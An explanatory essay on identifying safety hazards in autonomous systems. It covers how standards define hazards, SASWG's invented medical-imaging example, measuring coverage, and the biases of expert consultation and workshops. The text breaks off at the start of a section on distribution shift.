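# Identifying safety hazards in autonomous systems: the methods and their biases

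## What hazard identification has to find in an autonomous system

Hazard identification is the stage of safety engineering where people work out how a system could cause harm, before they judge how likely the harm is or decide what to do about it. Engineers have done this for decades with chemical plants, railways and aircraft. Autonomous systems are newer and harder to assess. They can operate without human control for some or all of a task, and they often rely on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Examples include self-driving cars, uncrewed ships, inspection robots and some diagnostic software.

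A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some conditions of its environment. For example, a freshly boiled kettle left at the edge of a worktop with its cord hanging down is a hazard, and the condition that can lead to harm is a toddler within reach of the cord. If she pulls it and the water scalds her, that is an accident, but the hazard exists even if nobody gets hurt. The causes are whatever brought the hazard about, such as a long cord, a badly placed socket or a parent in a hurry, and one hazard usually has several. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same kettle is a serious risk in a home with small children and a slight one in an office.

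How a team defines a hazard determines what the team looks for. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) compared how three standards define hazards and harm. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and harm as physical injury to people. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but are inadequate for conditions on the road, and it includes any hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property, animals and the environment as harm.

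These differences affect what a team records as a hazard. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Some robotaxis had stopped in the road because their software could not handle the situation safely. Nobody showed definitively that any of these cases harmed a person. A team working strictly from the ISO 26262 wording could decide that such a stop was not a hazard, because the vehicle did what its designers intended and hit no one. Under the broader definition, a car blocking a fire engine is a hazard.

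### The imaging example

*The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018) describes a medical system invented for trying out ideas like these by the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club. When a patient's records show the need for a diagnosis from an image, a scanner produces the image, conventional software pre-processes it, and a neural network (a program whose many numerical settings come from training on examples) returns one of three outputs. Re-Image requests another scan, for instance because the first image is poor. Treatment starts a course of therapy with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects. All-Clear means that no further action is needed. The developers train and test the network and then leave it fixed, so the same image always produces the same answer. None of the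 three outputs is safe for every patient. Even Re-Image, which seems cautious, worries a healthy patient needlessly and delays treatment for a sick one. Alexander and colleagues concede that the system is unrealistically simple, but its simplicity makes it a useful test case, because if nobody can show that this system is safe, there is little prospect of showing that self-driving cars are.

### Hazards of one system, challenges of a class

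Hazard identification can produce either of two things. One is a list of hazards for a particular system. For the imaging example, the list would include the system state in which the record shows All-Clear but the patient has the disease. This state leads to harm if nobody looks again before the disease advances.

The other product is a list of safety challenges, meaning difficulties in making a whole class of systems safe or showing that they are. For example, Alexander and colleagues say they know of no generally accepted list of the typical errors of neural networks, with ways to detect and correct them. This gap makes work harder for every developer who uses such a network, but it is not a state of any machine and injures nobody by itself. The University of York's *barriers to assurance* is another list of challenges, and one entry is how to ensure at handover that a human operator understands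 the situation well enough to take back control. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports a workshop at which six regulatory and assurance bodies contributed to a third list, for inspection robots. That list includes human-robot interaction and the need for users to understand the software's decisions.

Engineers use a hazard list to write safety requirements that address its entries, while a challenge list is for people who write guidance, fund research or regulate an industry. A challenge such as "users cannot understand the decisions" has no probability or severity until someone specifies which decision, by which system, misleads whom. It can still prompt an engineer to look for hazards. Asking the handover question may reveal several hazards in a car, but it reveals few in the imaging example, because no doctor stands by to take over in the middle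 of a classification.

### Why later work does not repair a missed hazard

According to Koopman and Widen, engineers in the car industry usually identify hazards, analyse the risk of each one, and add protection until no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk. They then deem the vehicle safe. If they miss a hazard, they don't estimate its risk, so they don't write a requirement to address it or design the protection and tests that would follow from one. The missed hazard therefore has no effect on whether they deem the vehicle safe.

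Adding up the risks does not help either, although UL 4600 strongly recommends a total for the whole vehicle. In its simplest form the total is

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p is the probability of the loss that a hazard could lead to, s is the severity of that loss, and n is the number of hazards on the list. A missing hazard contributes zero. Analysts can refine every p and every s as much as they like, and the total will still leave it out.

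Testing has a better chance of finding a missed hazard, but mostly by luck. Planned tests check requirements, and no requirement covers a hazard that was missed. A test set of scans with known diagnoses would measure how often the imaging network is wrong, but it would never show that the hospital sometimes files results under the wrong patient, because the test doesn't include filing. Open-ended trials can reveal unexpected hazards, and some people hope that self-driving cars will drive enough miles to show that they are safe. Alexander and colleagues list this among invalid solutions. Most miles are uneventful, and the emergencies that matter are rare. The evidence also can't be related to particular parts of the design, so any change to the system invalidates all of it.

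Sometimes a trial exposes an unlisted hazard and someone recognises it as one. This is late hazard identification, and the engineers then have to add the hazard to the list and start again from there. Under ISO 21448, developers do this systematically, running repeated rounds of experiments to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. Koopman and Widen point out that developers who use this method still have to assume they can reach a complete enough specification before the vehicle goes into service.

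### What autonomy changes

Some autonomous systems are old and have good safety records. London's Docklands Light Railway is one, with barriers that keep people off the tracks and a signalling system that controls the traffic. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the railway with newer systems, which operate without human control in complex environments, pursue objectives that people can only partly state, and often use machine learning in critical functions. Each of these conditions adds to what hazard identification has to find.

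Safety engineers have long relied on a human operator to notice trouble and recover from it, often without saying so. The ISO 26262 method for rating a hazard includes its controllability, and it is unclear what that means in a car with no driver. In older systems, a person also uses judgment to keep the vehicle within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its designers meant it to function, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Without that person, Koopman and Widen argue, the system itself has to refuse a mission outside its limits and respond acceptably when conditions change without warning. It can fail at either task, so hazard identification has to cover both. In the imaging example, the missing person is the radiologist who would have noticed that the scan showed the wrong part of the body.

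Open environments are harder because analysts do not know what to include. SASWG accepts in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022) that developers of many autonomous systems cannot define precisely in advance what will be around the system or how it will behave. Hazards also depend on the setting. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that might be physically identical in a factory and in a retirement home but pose different hazards in each. They conclude that for many systems the only realistic approach is to identify hazards scenario by scenario, and they raise the concern that the scenarios may not be sufficient. That should be a large concern, because analysts who leave out a scenario miss every hazard that arises only in it.

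Developers also cannot write down all of an autonomous system's objectives. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, but the developers of an autonomous car have to give those details to the machine. Much of hazard identification consists of asking how behaviour might depart from what the designers intended, and analysts have nothing to compare the behaviour with where nobody stated the intention.

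Machine learning makes this worse because the data partly replace the specification. In an earlier edition of its guidance, SASWG (2020) explained that training data encode the requirements only implicitly, as a relation between inputs and desired outputs, so nobody can review those requirements directly. The network's behaviour may also become unreliable when the inputs in service differ statistically from those in development (distribution shift). A new model of scanner could be enough to cause this. The failure may also go unnoticed, because other parts of the system can often detect a dead sensor, but a wrong All-Clear returned with high confidence looks the same as a correct one.

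Finally, harm can occur without any component failing. In one case Koopman and Widen collected, a robotaxi ran into the articulated bus it was following because its software tracked the front half of the bus and disregarded the back half. Another manufacturer had programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a safety recall. Koopman and Widen report no broken part in either case, so an analyst who asked only how each component might break would have missed both hazards.

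McDermid and colleagues insist that engineers still have to look for single points of failure, and that established methods need additions more than replacement. But engineers also have more to find in an autonomous system. Alexander (2018) refers to "many new paths to accidents" in the terms of reference for the *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*.

### SASWG's 2018 exercise

In January 2018, SASWG published *Safety-Related Challenges for Autonomous Systems*, a list of challenges meant to help it work out what its guidance would have to cover. According to the list's catalogue summary, the group looked for significant challenges, such as those that apply to a range of autonomous systems, matter in several industries and will probably take considerable effort to resolve.

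According to the wiki page *Safety*, the group drew on four kinds of material: the opinions of experts in the air, automotive, defence and maritime domains; a set of modelled example systems with their possible uses; an analysis of control software; and a set of accidents. The page describes the accident set as small but representative, which is a strong claim for a small set. The combination is still sensible because it covers what practitioners already know, what analysts can imagine, what software can do wrong in principle, and what has in fact gone wrong.

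Alexander and colleagues describe a group that prefers concrete examples, even fictitious ones, to abstract discussion, and that focuses on specific tasks and environments. Yet the group's criteria for significance favour whatever applies widely. That is reasonable for guidance across industries, but a hazard analyst who used the same criteria would risk overlooking deadly hazards, since one peculiar to a single scanner in a single hospital can still kill a patient.

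### Omission and overgeneralisation

A method for finding hazards or challenges can make two kinds of error. An omission is a real hazard or challenge that the method fails to find. An overgeneralisation is a finding from one case, domain or technology that someone applies to systems where it does not hold. Carelessness can cause either error, and another session with different people may then correct it. Errors caused by bias are harder to correct, because an analyst who always begins with broken components will miss the articulated bus every time.

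A single list can lead to both overgeneralisation and omissions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues published a catalogue of ways learning systems can fail, which Alexander and colleagues judged to be biased towards reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. One entry is unsafe exploration, where the program tries an action to see what happens and causes damage. Applying that entry to the imaging example would be overgeneralising, because its network is fixed before use and does not explore. An analyst who treated the catalogue as complete could also miss hazards, and Amodei and colleagues did not claim that it was exhaustive.

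Overgeneralisation is most harmful when it leads people to assume that what is safe in one system is safe in another. Vehicle designers often treat stopping as the safe response when the software cannot reliably determine what to do. The imaging example has no equivalent safe response, though Re-Image looks like one. Stopping is not reliably safe even for cars, since stopped driverless cars have obstructed firefighters in San Francisco.

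Findings from one domain can apply in another, but each needs to be checked. Alexander expected many of the underlying challenges to be similar across domains. The organisers of a 2019 workshop started from autonomous ships and asked whether the difficulties there were specific to the sea. According to the *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2019), they brought together 47 specialists to discuss questions of this kind. By 2024 the series had reached its fifth workshop, which Dugan, Utne and Thieme (2025) summarise, and covered cars, ships, robots and industrial automation. A team that borrows freely from other domains will omit less but overgeneralise more than one that accepts only what it has confirmed for its own system.

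### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of the existing hazards that a method finds:

coverage = hazards found that are real ÷ all real hazards

Coverage is hard to measure because the total number of real hazards is unknown. A team that finds 30 real hazards has 75% coverage if there are 40 and 50% if there are 60, and it cannot tell from its own list which is correct. The total can also grow after the analysis because, as Alexander and colleagues warn, novel threats can appear at any time. Coverage also doesn't account for false entries. A team that wrote down every misfortune it could imagine would score well but leave the engineers with an unusable list, so the coverage figure has to be reported with a count of the entries that do not apply.

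Since nobody has the true list of hazards, people use substitutes, most commonly a reference list from somewhere else. SASWG did something similar with its guidance, though it was checking assurance objectives and not hazards. For the lowest of its three levels, the group compared its chosen framework with other published ones, labelled whatever did not fit "Not Addressed", and concluded that there were no significant omissions relative to those comparators. However, two of the comparators came from papers at the Safety-Critical Systems Club's own symposium, and people who attend the same meetings may well overlook the same things. The group also checked its objectives against a 1996 list of requirements for neural networks, which it valued for its independence from recent trends. Another drawback of a reference list is that a team gets no credit for finding a real hazard that is missing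 from it.

Seeding measures coverage without relying on an outside list. Someone plants known hazards in a design description, for instance by removing the check that a scan comes from an approved scanner, and then counts how many the team reports. If the team finds eight out of ten, its coverage of the planted hazards is 80%. That figure applies to the real hazards only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. They may not be, because someone had to think of each planted hazard, and the real ones may include some that are harder to think of.

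Events in the field don't have that limitation. For the imaging example, Alexander and colleagues suggest recording how many All-Clear patients later report symptoms. To use this record as evidence about coverage, someone has to trace each event to its hazard and check whether the original list included it. Any list would include a missed diagnosis, but it might omit a mix-up of patient files. This evidence is the most direct available, but also the slowest. It arrives after patients have been harmed, and a rare but catastrophic hazard may not cause an event for years.

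The last substitute is agreement between two teams that analyse the same design without talking to each other and then compare their lists of hazards. If each list has many real hazards that the other lacks, neither is close to complete. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because the teams may have found nearly everything or may share the same training and blind spots. Assuming the teams' findings are independent, analysts can also use the size of the overlap to estimate roughly how many hazards both teams missed.

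## Consulting domain experts

The simplest way to start looking for hazards is to ask people who already know the work. A radiographer knows which patients cannot lie still for a scan, and a ship's engineer knows which alarms the crew no longer trusts. Design documents rarely mention such details. Analysts can also consult these experts before the design is finished. However, most experts learned from systems controlled by people, so what they know may not apply to an autonomous one.

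### Running a consultation

The analyst should choose experts according to what each can observe. Operators know how the task goes in difficult conditions. Maintainers know how the equipment decays and which workarounds keep it running. Developers know which parts of the software they doubted, and a regulator may have seen the same mistake at several companies. The people affected by a system know about harmful failures that the organisation never hears of, such as a recall letter sent to an old address.

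Teams can easily consult too narrow a group. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) studied how twelve experts, all safety specialists or engineers, rated the hazards of a small driverless pod. That suited their purpose, but a team looking for new hazards would also want to hear from other road users, such as cyclists. The roundtable behind the National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* was broader, with technical, legal and policy experts discussing road, air, sea and rail.

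Next, the analyst briefs the experts. In *Eliciting Expert Judgment*, Fischhoff (1983) drew on fields that rely on asking questions, such as anthropology and survey research. He concluded that people have far more opportunities to misunderstand a question than most questioners suppose, and that the misunderstandings are hard to predict. A briefing therefore has to cover what the system does, where it will work, who will be near it and what "hazard" means. It should also list what the developers have not yet decided, or each expert will make their own assumptions. It should not include a draft list of hazards, because experts who see one first tend to think of similar hazards.

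The experts then write down their own answers before discussing anything. Once people have heard each other, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Fischhoff gives an example from economics, where forecasters took agreement between their models as a sign that the models were valid. But the forecasters also watched one another's models and adjusted their own when they produced unusual predictions.

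After that, the analyst asks about particular situations. Fischhoff suggests that many experts meet their subject one case at a time, whereas the people questioning them usually want a summary. A radiographer may never have worked out how often scans end up in the wrong record, but she can probably describe the last time it happened and how somebody noticed. The analyst can then vary the case by asking what would have happened on a night shift, or if two patients had the same surname, or if nobody had been going to look at the image.

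The main danger in merging the experts' answers is combining different problems into one entry. A radiographer and a software developer may both write "poor image", one thinking of a patient who moved and the other of a file that lost detail in transmission. These problems need different protection, so the analyst should keep the original wording beside the merged entry. The analyst should also separate hazards from causes at this stage and list general challenges separately.

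Finally, the analyst records any disagreement between experts and the assumptions behind it. Two experts who disagree about whether a wrong All-Clear is dangerous may assume different things about whether a doctor will see the patient again, which someone can check. A majority vote would hide this difference, and could also remove a hazard that only one person was in a position to notice.

### Interviews, workshops and Delphi rounds

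These steps fit several formats. Interviews are the best format for learning how people really do a job, because an expert can describe mistakes and shortcuts that she would not mention in front of her manager, and the analyst can follow up on anything odd. However, interviews take a lot of time, and no other expert is there to add to an answer or object to it. An analyst can also carry a fixed idea of what matters from one interview to the next.

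A workshop lets experts react to each other and find hazards that none of them would have found alone. For example, a maintainer might mention that a sensor drifts in cold weather, and a developer might then realise that the software cannot detect this. However, confident or senior people speak more, and the group may spend an hour on the first interesting subject. Khastgir and colleagues used a format that helps with the first problem. They sat participants at three tables and moved people between tables after some rounds, so that nobody worked with the same group throughout. HAZOP teams also meet in a room, but they work through a design with guide words and depend less on what comes to mind.

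In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires without meeting. A facilitator summarises their answers without names and returns the summary so that they can revise them. This repeats for a few rounds, often until the answers stop changing much. Junior experts can contradict senior ones without knowing it, and people on different continents can take part. But the facilitator can't easily probe an answer, and the process takes weeks. Repeated rounds also tend to make answers converge. This is useful when experts are rating hazards, but when they are trying to find them, a hazard known to only one maintainer will look like an outlier in every summary and may be dropped.

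A sensible sequence is to interview operators and maintainers first, then hold a workshop on the merged results, and keep Delphi rounds for setting priorities or for experts who cannot travel. If there is only time for a workshop, starting with ten minutes of silent writing preserves some of the experts' independence from one another.

### What SASWG's experts listed

In SASWG's 2018 exercise, experts from different industries raised challenges. The wiki page *Safety* lists sixteen in its summary: five each for air and automotive, four for maritime and two for defence.

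Communication is a heading in three of the four domains, but the hazards differ. Pilots and air traffic controllers now talk to each other, and an autonomous aircraft will probably need a digital channel instead. Cars may have to switch smoothly between links to other cars, the roadside and traffic control, and a car could be in trouble if a link dropped during a manoeuvre with other vehicles. Ships have long communication paths to their operators and must be able to govern themselves while out of reach.

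The loss of a human fallback is another recurring concern. When satellite navigation fails, a pilot can take over and look out of the window, but it is not obvious what an autonomous aircraft would do. The car experts worried that a driver who is supposed to take over may not be ready.

Other challenges appear in only one domain but plausibly apply in others. The extensions in the last column of this table follow from how the other systems work and were not made by SASWG.

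| Challenge | Domain where SASWG listed it | Other systems it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that change the system's behaviour | Automotive | Ships, aircraft and diagnostic software |
| Too much trust in simulation | Automotive | Any system whose developers test it mainly in simulation |
| Loss of the human senses that notice a machine is unwell | Air | Ships and trains, where crews notice odd noises and smells |
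| Goals of the mission that conflict with safety | Defence | Rescue robots and automated ambulances |
| Weather that the system cannot go around | Maritime | Cars and small drones |
| Hostile adversaries | Maritime | Military systems, cars and hospital software |

The last row shows the strangest omission, since military systems have adversaries by definition. The defence experts may have taken the point for granted. Aviation experts may similarly have left out weather because their industry has dealt with storms for decades and SASWG wanted problems that autonomy makes newly difficult. Some items may also have been lost when someone condensed the original document for the wiki. A gap therefore doesn't prove that the experts were unaware of the problem, but an analyst who reused the list to identify hazards would still inherit the gap.

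Updates are the clearest example of a general challenge placed under too narrow a domain. The car experts had three concerns: that a system might lose important old behaviour as it learned from recent experience, that it would have to balance its own experience against experience from the cloud, and that vehicles would end up with inconsistent software versions. None of these concerns is specific to cars, and a year later the same working group treated updates as a general issue. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019) discussed nightly updates and asked whether every vehicle in a fleet, or every data centre, should change to a new version at the same time, or whether the operator should deliberately keep some variety.

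### What the IWASS workshops added

In 2021, the International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety (IWASS) brought together 49 participants from several domains, representing 39 organisations and nine countries. It was held online because of the pandemic. Five domain experts presented the challenges of their fields on the first day, and the participants split into parallel sessions on specific topics on the second. This order makes sense because people hear how another industry describes its problems before they start generalising.

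The 2024 workshop in Krakow was smaller, with 30 participants from 23 organisations and 11 countries. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports that two groups discussed five topics: deployments and incidents, interaction with people, continuous safety assessment, trust in AI, and sensors. Two subjects that SASWG's experts had placed in a single domain came up here as general ones. Participants said that over-the-air updates could threaten a system's stability and security, and they raised misuse and malicious intent in the session on human interaction. They also argued that existing models of human error need adapting now that more operators supervise from a distance, as in shipping and nuclear power.

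The comparison of delays is probably the most useful result for a hazard analyst. Ships respond slowly to their controls and get little help from infrastructure, so their software has to predict far ahead. Trains also take a long time to stop, but their structured environment and good trackside support make prediction easier. Road vehicles have to react quickly to constantly changing surroundings. An analyst with a new system can judge which industry's experience applies by asking how long the system takes to respond and how predictable its surroundings are, conditions that few lists of challenges include.

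Much of the rest is too general to identify a hazard. For example, participants called for intuitive interfaces and for sensor tests under real conditions. Few developers would disagree, but they still wouldn't know what could go wrong with their own machine. The session summaries also attribute views to "participants" or "several participants" without saying how many held them or which industry they came from, so a reader cannot tell whether participants from the shipping and car industries disagreed.

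Three university institutes organise IWASS, and attendance is by invitation only. This probably helps people speak frankly, but it may also give successive editions the same blind spots.

### How reliable expert ratings are

Analysts first ask experts to list the hazards, and usually then ask how serious each one is. Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistent the answers to the second question are.

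Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often people are in a situation where it could hurt them) and controllability (how likely a driver or someone else is to avoid the harm). They then use a table to convert the three ratings into one of five levels. The lowest is QM, which requires nothing beyond ordinary quality management. The other four are Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest.

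The twelve participants worked in three groups of four. Each group rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds. Both events involved a pod with no steering wheel, no pedals and a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod travelled into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked when it should not have. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. For instance, a pod moving faster than 16 km/h that met a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h received S3, the highest severity rating. This table shows how many levels separated the highest group rating from the lowest.

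| Round | Rules in use | Pod travels into a person | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | No | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 0 |

In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, which requires demanding development methods, and the third rated it QM, which requires no special treatment. This is a large disagreement, given that all three groups had the same description of the pod and eight of the participants had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262.

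The rules helped less than Khastgir and colleagues had hoped. In the third round, the groups gave three different levels for each event. In the fourth, they all gave the braking event ASIL A, but two groups rated its severity S1 and the other S2. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they and other experts were almost certain that everyone would choose the top rating, but for the collision, exposure varied more than either of the other ratings.

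All three groups of participants said that the variation came from their members' different perspectives. One group attributed this to experience and training, and another said that experts from different cultures understood severity and exposure differently. Khastgir and colleagues also found that the groups had started from different assumptions about the pod, which is a good argument for a fuller briefing. They add that strict levels cost more to meet, so the car industry always has a reason to prefer low ones.

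With only three groups and two events, the study can't show how much rules help in general. It also had no comparison group that did all four rounds without rules, so some of the change could have come from practice. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the ratings were reliable (different people reach the same answer), not that they were valid (the answer is right). The researchers told participants not to question the rules, and some of the rules look odd. For example, with an obstacle less than 6 metres away, less than a second to impact and fairly strong braking, a pod below 11 km/h counted as harder to control than one at 11 to 16 km/h. If that rule is wrong, participants who all followed it would have agreed on a wrong rating. Khastgir and colleagues left the validity of their rules to later work.

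The study had experts rate hazards that other experts had already found. If two groups rate the same event differently, they can't both be right. But when groups are looking for hazards, each may correctly list some that the other missed, and the analyst can keep both lists.

### Why experts don't notice what is missing

Analysts often show experts a draft list and ask whether anything is missing. Experiments on fault trees suggest that this works badly. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and divides its possible causes into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people trees for the event "a car fails to start" and varied how the trees presented the causes, including the number of branches.

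The abstract of *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of a fault tree. Someone who sees a tree without its battery and fuel branches should assign much more probability to causes outside the tree. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Splitting one branch into two made that part of the problem seem more important.

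A later paper, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), examined why people don't move all of a pruned branch's probability to the branch for "all other" causes. If the missing branches account for 40% of failures, the "all other" figure should rise by 40 percentage points, but it rises by less. The main explanation it found was availability, the tendency to judge a cause likely when it comes to mind easily. Causes that are not on the page don't come to mind easily. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to also contributed.

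These experiments were about starting cars, not autonomous systems, and the participants estimated probabilities rather than listing hazards. But Fischhoff later applied the finding to specialists. He wrote that once experts start thinking about a system in one way, other ways of thinking about it become much less accessible to them. He therefore suggested that the questioner touch on several perspectives before going into any of them in depth. In the imaging example, the questioner could spend five minutes each on the patient's route through the hospital, what happens to the image file, and the people who act on the result before anyone discusses the neural network.

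The branch-splitting result implies that a hazard list with five entries for sensor faults and one for "staff errors" will make sensors look like the bigger problem, even if the imbalance only reflects who attended the workshop.

### When an expert's judgement is worth relying on

How far to trust an expert depends partly on what she is claiming. If a maintainer says that a scanner once returned to its factory settings after a repair, she has established that this can happen, and the analyst can add it to the list of hazards at once. If she estimates that it happens about once a year, someone should compare her figure with the service records. If she says that the list now includes everything that can go wrong with the scanner, she has almost no way of knowing whether that is true.

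Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Fischhoff reported that people have a partial sense of how much they know but usually err towards overconfidence, and that little except intensive training corrects this. The evidence in 1983 suggested that experts had the same problem in their own fields, but he considered it inconclusive.

Experts also need feedback to learn how good their judgements are, and some get it much sooner than others. Fischhoff pointed out that when air traffic controllers ask for information badly, the mistake may show very quickly, whereas a badly designed employment survey can mislead economic planners for years. Safety judgements vary in much the same way. A radiographer who predicts that an image will be blurred soon learns whether she was right. But an engineer who judges that a rare failure will never happen may retire before anyone finds out, so even long experience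 will have taught him little about how reliable such judgements are. For a new autonomous system, experts' statements about the task and its surroundings therefore deserve more weight than their estimates of how often the new software will fail.

### Four biases, and what to do about them

Experts tend to look for hazards by starting from present practice. Several items on SASWG's list describe something that autonomy removes, such as the pilot's senses, the pilot's view out of the window or the controller's voice. This approach helps to find what a new system will lack, but it tends to miss the hazards the system adds. If a manufacturer sends a faulty update to every car overnight, for example, thousands could have the same fault by morning, and nothing comparable happens to human drivers. To find such hazards, an analyst can ask what the system could do that no person in the job would,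 and can describe the task without mentioning who does it now. Both techniques depend on the analyst's imagination, though, and the analyst probably learned from the same practice.

Skill is another source of bias, because people who handle a hazard well often stop thinking of it as one. Pilots learn an aircraft's normal sounds and vibration and may react to a change before they can say what it was, while someone flying a drone from the ground has only what the screen displays. If the analyst asks pilots for a list of hazards, they may never mention this monitoring. The best remedy is to watch people work and ask them to explain what they just did, or to take them through a recent incident minute by minute. But observers mostly see ordinary days, and an operator who has always corrected a fault without noticing has no incident to recall.

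Many domain experts also have little experience of machine-learned behaviour. A radiologist has worked with tired and careless colleagues, but not with one whose diagnosis changes because of a tiny alteration to the image. Neural networks can fail this way. Alexander and colleagues cite adversarial examples, in which a small, carefully chosen change to the input produces an undesirable change in the output. Fischhoff notes that survey researchers have long known that people will offer opinions even on issues that do not exist, so experts may not admit when a question is beyond their knowledge. The analyst should therefore accept "I don't know" as an answer and record it as a gap to investigate. It helps to show the experts some real failures of similar networks and to pair each expert with a developer, although the demonstrations can lead everyone to look for the failures they have just seen.

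The last bias is to assume that a problem in one domain exists in all of them. For example, the wiki page on SASWG's list states in its general discussion that autonomous systems rely largely on constant evolution through machine learning, so safety procedures must be constantly revised too. This is true of some systems, but not of the imaging example with its fixed network. To prevent this bias, the analyst can write beside each item the condition it depends on, such as "the system changes while in service", and ask someone from another domain whether the condition holds there. But the person who proposes an item may not know what it depends on. A car engineer who has never worked on a ship may not realise that "stop and wait" only works if the vehicle stays where it stops.

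### The imaging example: an illustration

In this invented example, a hospital asks a radiologist, a radiographer, a maintenance engineer, a developer of the network and a representative of former patients to list the hazards of the imaging system. Each writes alone for twenty minutes, and an analyst then interviews them one at a time.

The radiologist's written list consists almost entirely of wrong diagnoses. When the analyst asks about the last scan that surprised her, she describes one that showed no sign of the disease she was looking for but had a suspicious mass near the edge of the picture. She had phoned the patient's doctor, and she left the case off her list because she considers such a call ordinary courtesy. None of the system's three outputs covers this finding. Treatment would start the wrong therapy, Re-Image would produce the same picture again, and All-Clear would be correct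 about the disease but would send the patient home without follow-up on the mass.

The radiographer brings up patients with metal implants, whose images will never be good enough. The network could return Re-Image every time, and because no staff read the images, a patient might have four scans without anyone asking why. The maintenance engineer mentions the factory settings. The patients' representative worries that the words "All-Clear" may lead people to ignore new symptoms for months.

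In the workshop, the developer objects to the hazard the radiologist raised. He says the network's task is to find one disease, and anything else in the picture is outside its scope. The radiologist replies that patients and their doctors will not know that. The analyst records both positions and notes that the disagreement depends on whether a person will still look at each scan for other reasons. The hospital's managers have to answer that question, and they had assumed that the radiologists would still look at the scans.

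Someone then suggests copying "behaviour updates" from the car industry. That item applies only if the system changes in service, and this network does not. But Alexander and colleagues allow the developers to use observations from service to build an improved version, so the analyst keeps the item and limits it to the day when a new version replaces the old one.

By the end of the afternoon the group has listed 23 hazards and feels it has been thorough. Nobody has mentioned an attacker, and none of the five people in the room has ever worked in security. Alexander and colleagues note that an attacker could subvert the system through the software that prepares each image for the network.

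## Working through an invented system

Experts draw on their work experience, which cannot include systems that do not exist yet. Analysts can instead invent such a system, describe it in enough detail that everyone pictures the same thing, and work out how it could hurt someone.

An invented system has no owner, so a team can publish the whole design, including its weaknesses, without giving away a company's secrets. People from rival firms can criticise it freely because none of them has to defend it. Alexander and colleagues also saw examples as a way to avoid wasted effort. Members of SASWG had watched similar initiatives fail, often because the work became too complicated or too vague, so the group favoured examples, even "fictitious and overly simple" ones. It expected people to solve many specific cases before they generalised. The group's guidance (SCSC, 2020) follows the same preference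 and deliberately leaves "autonomous" undefined, on the assumption that people can usually recognise an autonomous system even though a general definition is hard to write.

### From a description to a list of hazards

The analyst begins by specifying the task, the environment, the people involved and the technology. "An AI that helps with scans" is too vague, because one reader will imagine a program that sorts images for a radiologist and another, one that orders treatment. The imaging example avoids this ambiguity by having only three outputs, each with a stated consequence.

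The analyst then writes down every assumption, even those that seem obvious. Alexander and colleagues list three: conventional software, which they mostly set aside, prepares each image; a neural network classifies it; and the network stays fixed after development. Elsewhere they assume that images come only from suitable scanners. They also make assumptions that they do not list, such as that each scan belongs to the patient named in the record. It helps to mark the assumptions made only to simplify the example, since these are the most likely to hide a hazard.

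Before considering any failure, the analyst follows one ordinary patient through the system, from the record that prompts a scan to the result added to that record. At each step, the analyst notes who relies on its output, because a mistake there will hurt or mislead them.

The next question is what harm each wrong output does. Three possible outputs and three possible needs give nine combinations, six of them wrong.

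| What the patient needed | System returns Re-Image | System returns Treatment | System returns All-Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-Image | Correct | Side effects, perhaps for a disease the patient does not have | A poor image may hide the disease |
| Treatment | Treatment starts late | Correct | The disease advances untreated |
| All-Clear | Wasted resources and needless worry | Side effects with no benefit | Correct |

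Alexander and colleagues describe the two wrong uses of Re-Image, and the other entries follow from their description of the system. Every column contains a harm, so no output is always safe. Alexander and colleagues mention in a footnote that the system must also always return a diagnosis, and do so within a specific time, so a complete table would need columns for no answer and a late answer.

Finally, the analyst changes the assumptions one at a time and repeats the questions. Because only one assumption changes each time, the analyst can tell which one was hiding each new hazard. However, this misses hazards that appear only when two assumptions change together. Ten assumptions give 10 single changes but 45 pairs, so most teams will have to choose which pairs to examine.

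### Three ways the data can shift

Developers train and test the network on one collection of scans, and the hospital then uses it on another. Alexander and colleagues require the two collections to be statistically indistinguishable, both image by image and as wholes. Comparing them as wholes is necessary because a hospital's scans can drift while each image still looks ordinary.

They distinguish three kinds of distribution shift. In the definitions below, x is the image, y is the correct answer, and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the image. The figures are invented.

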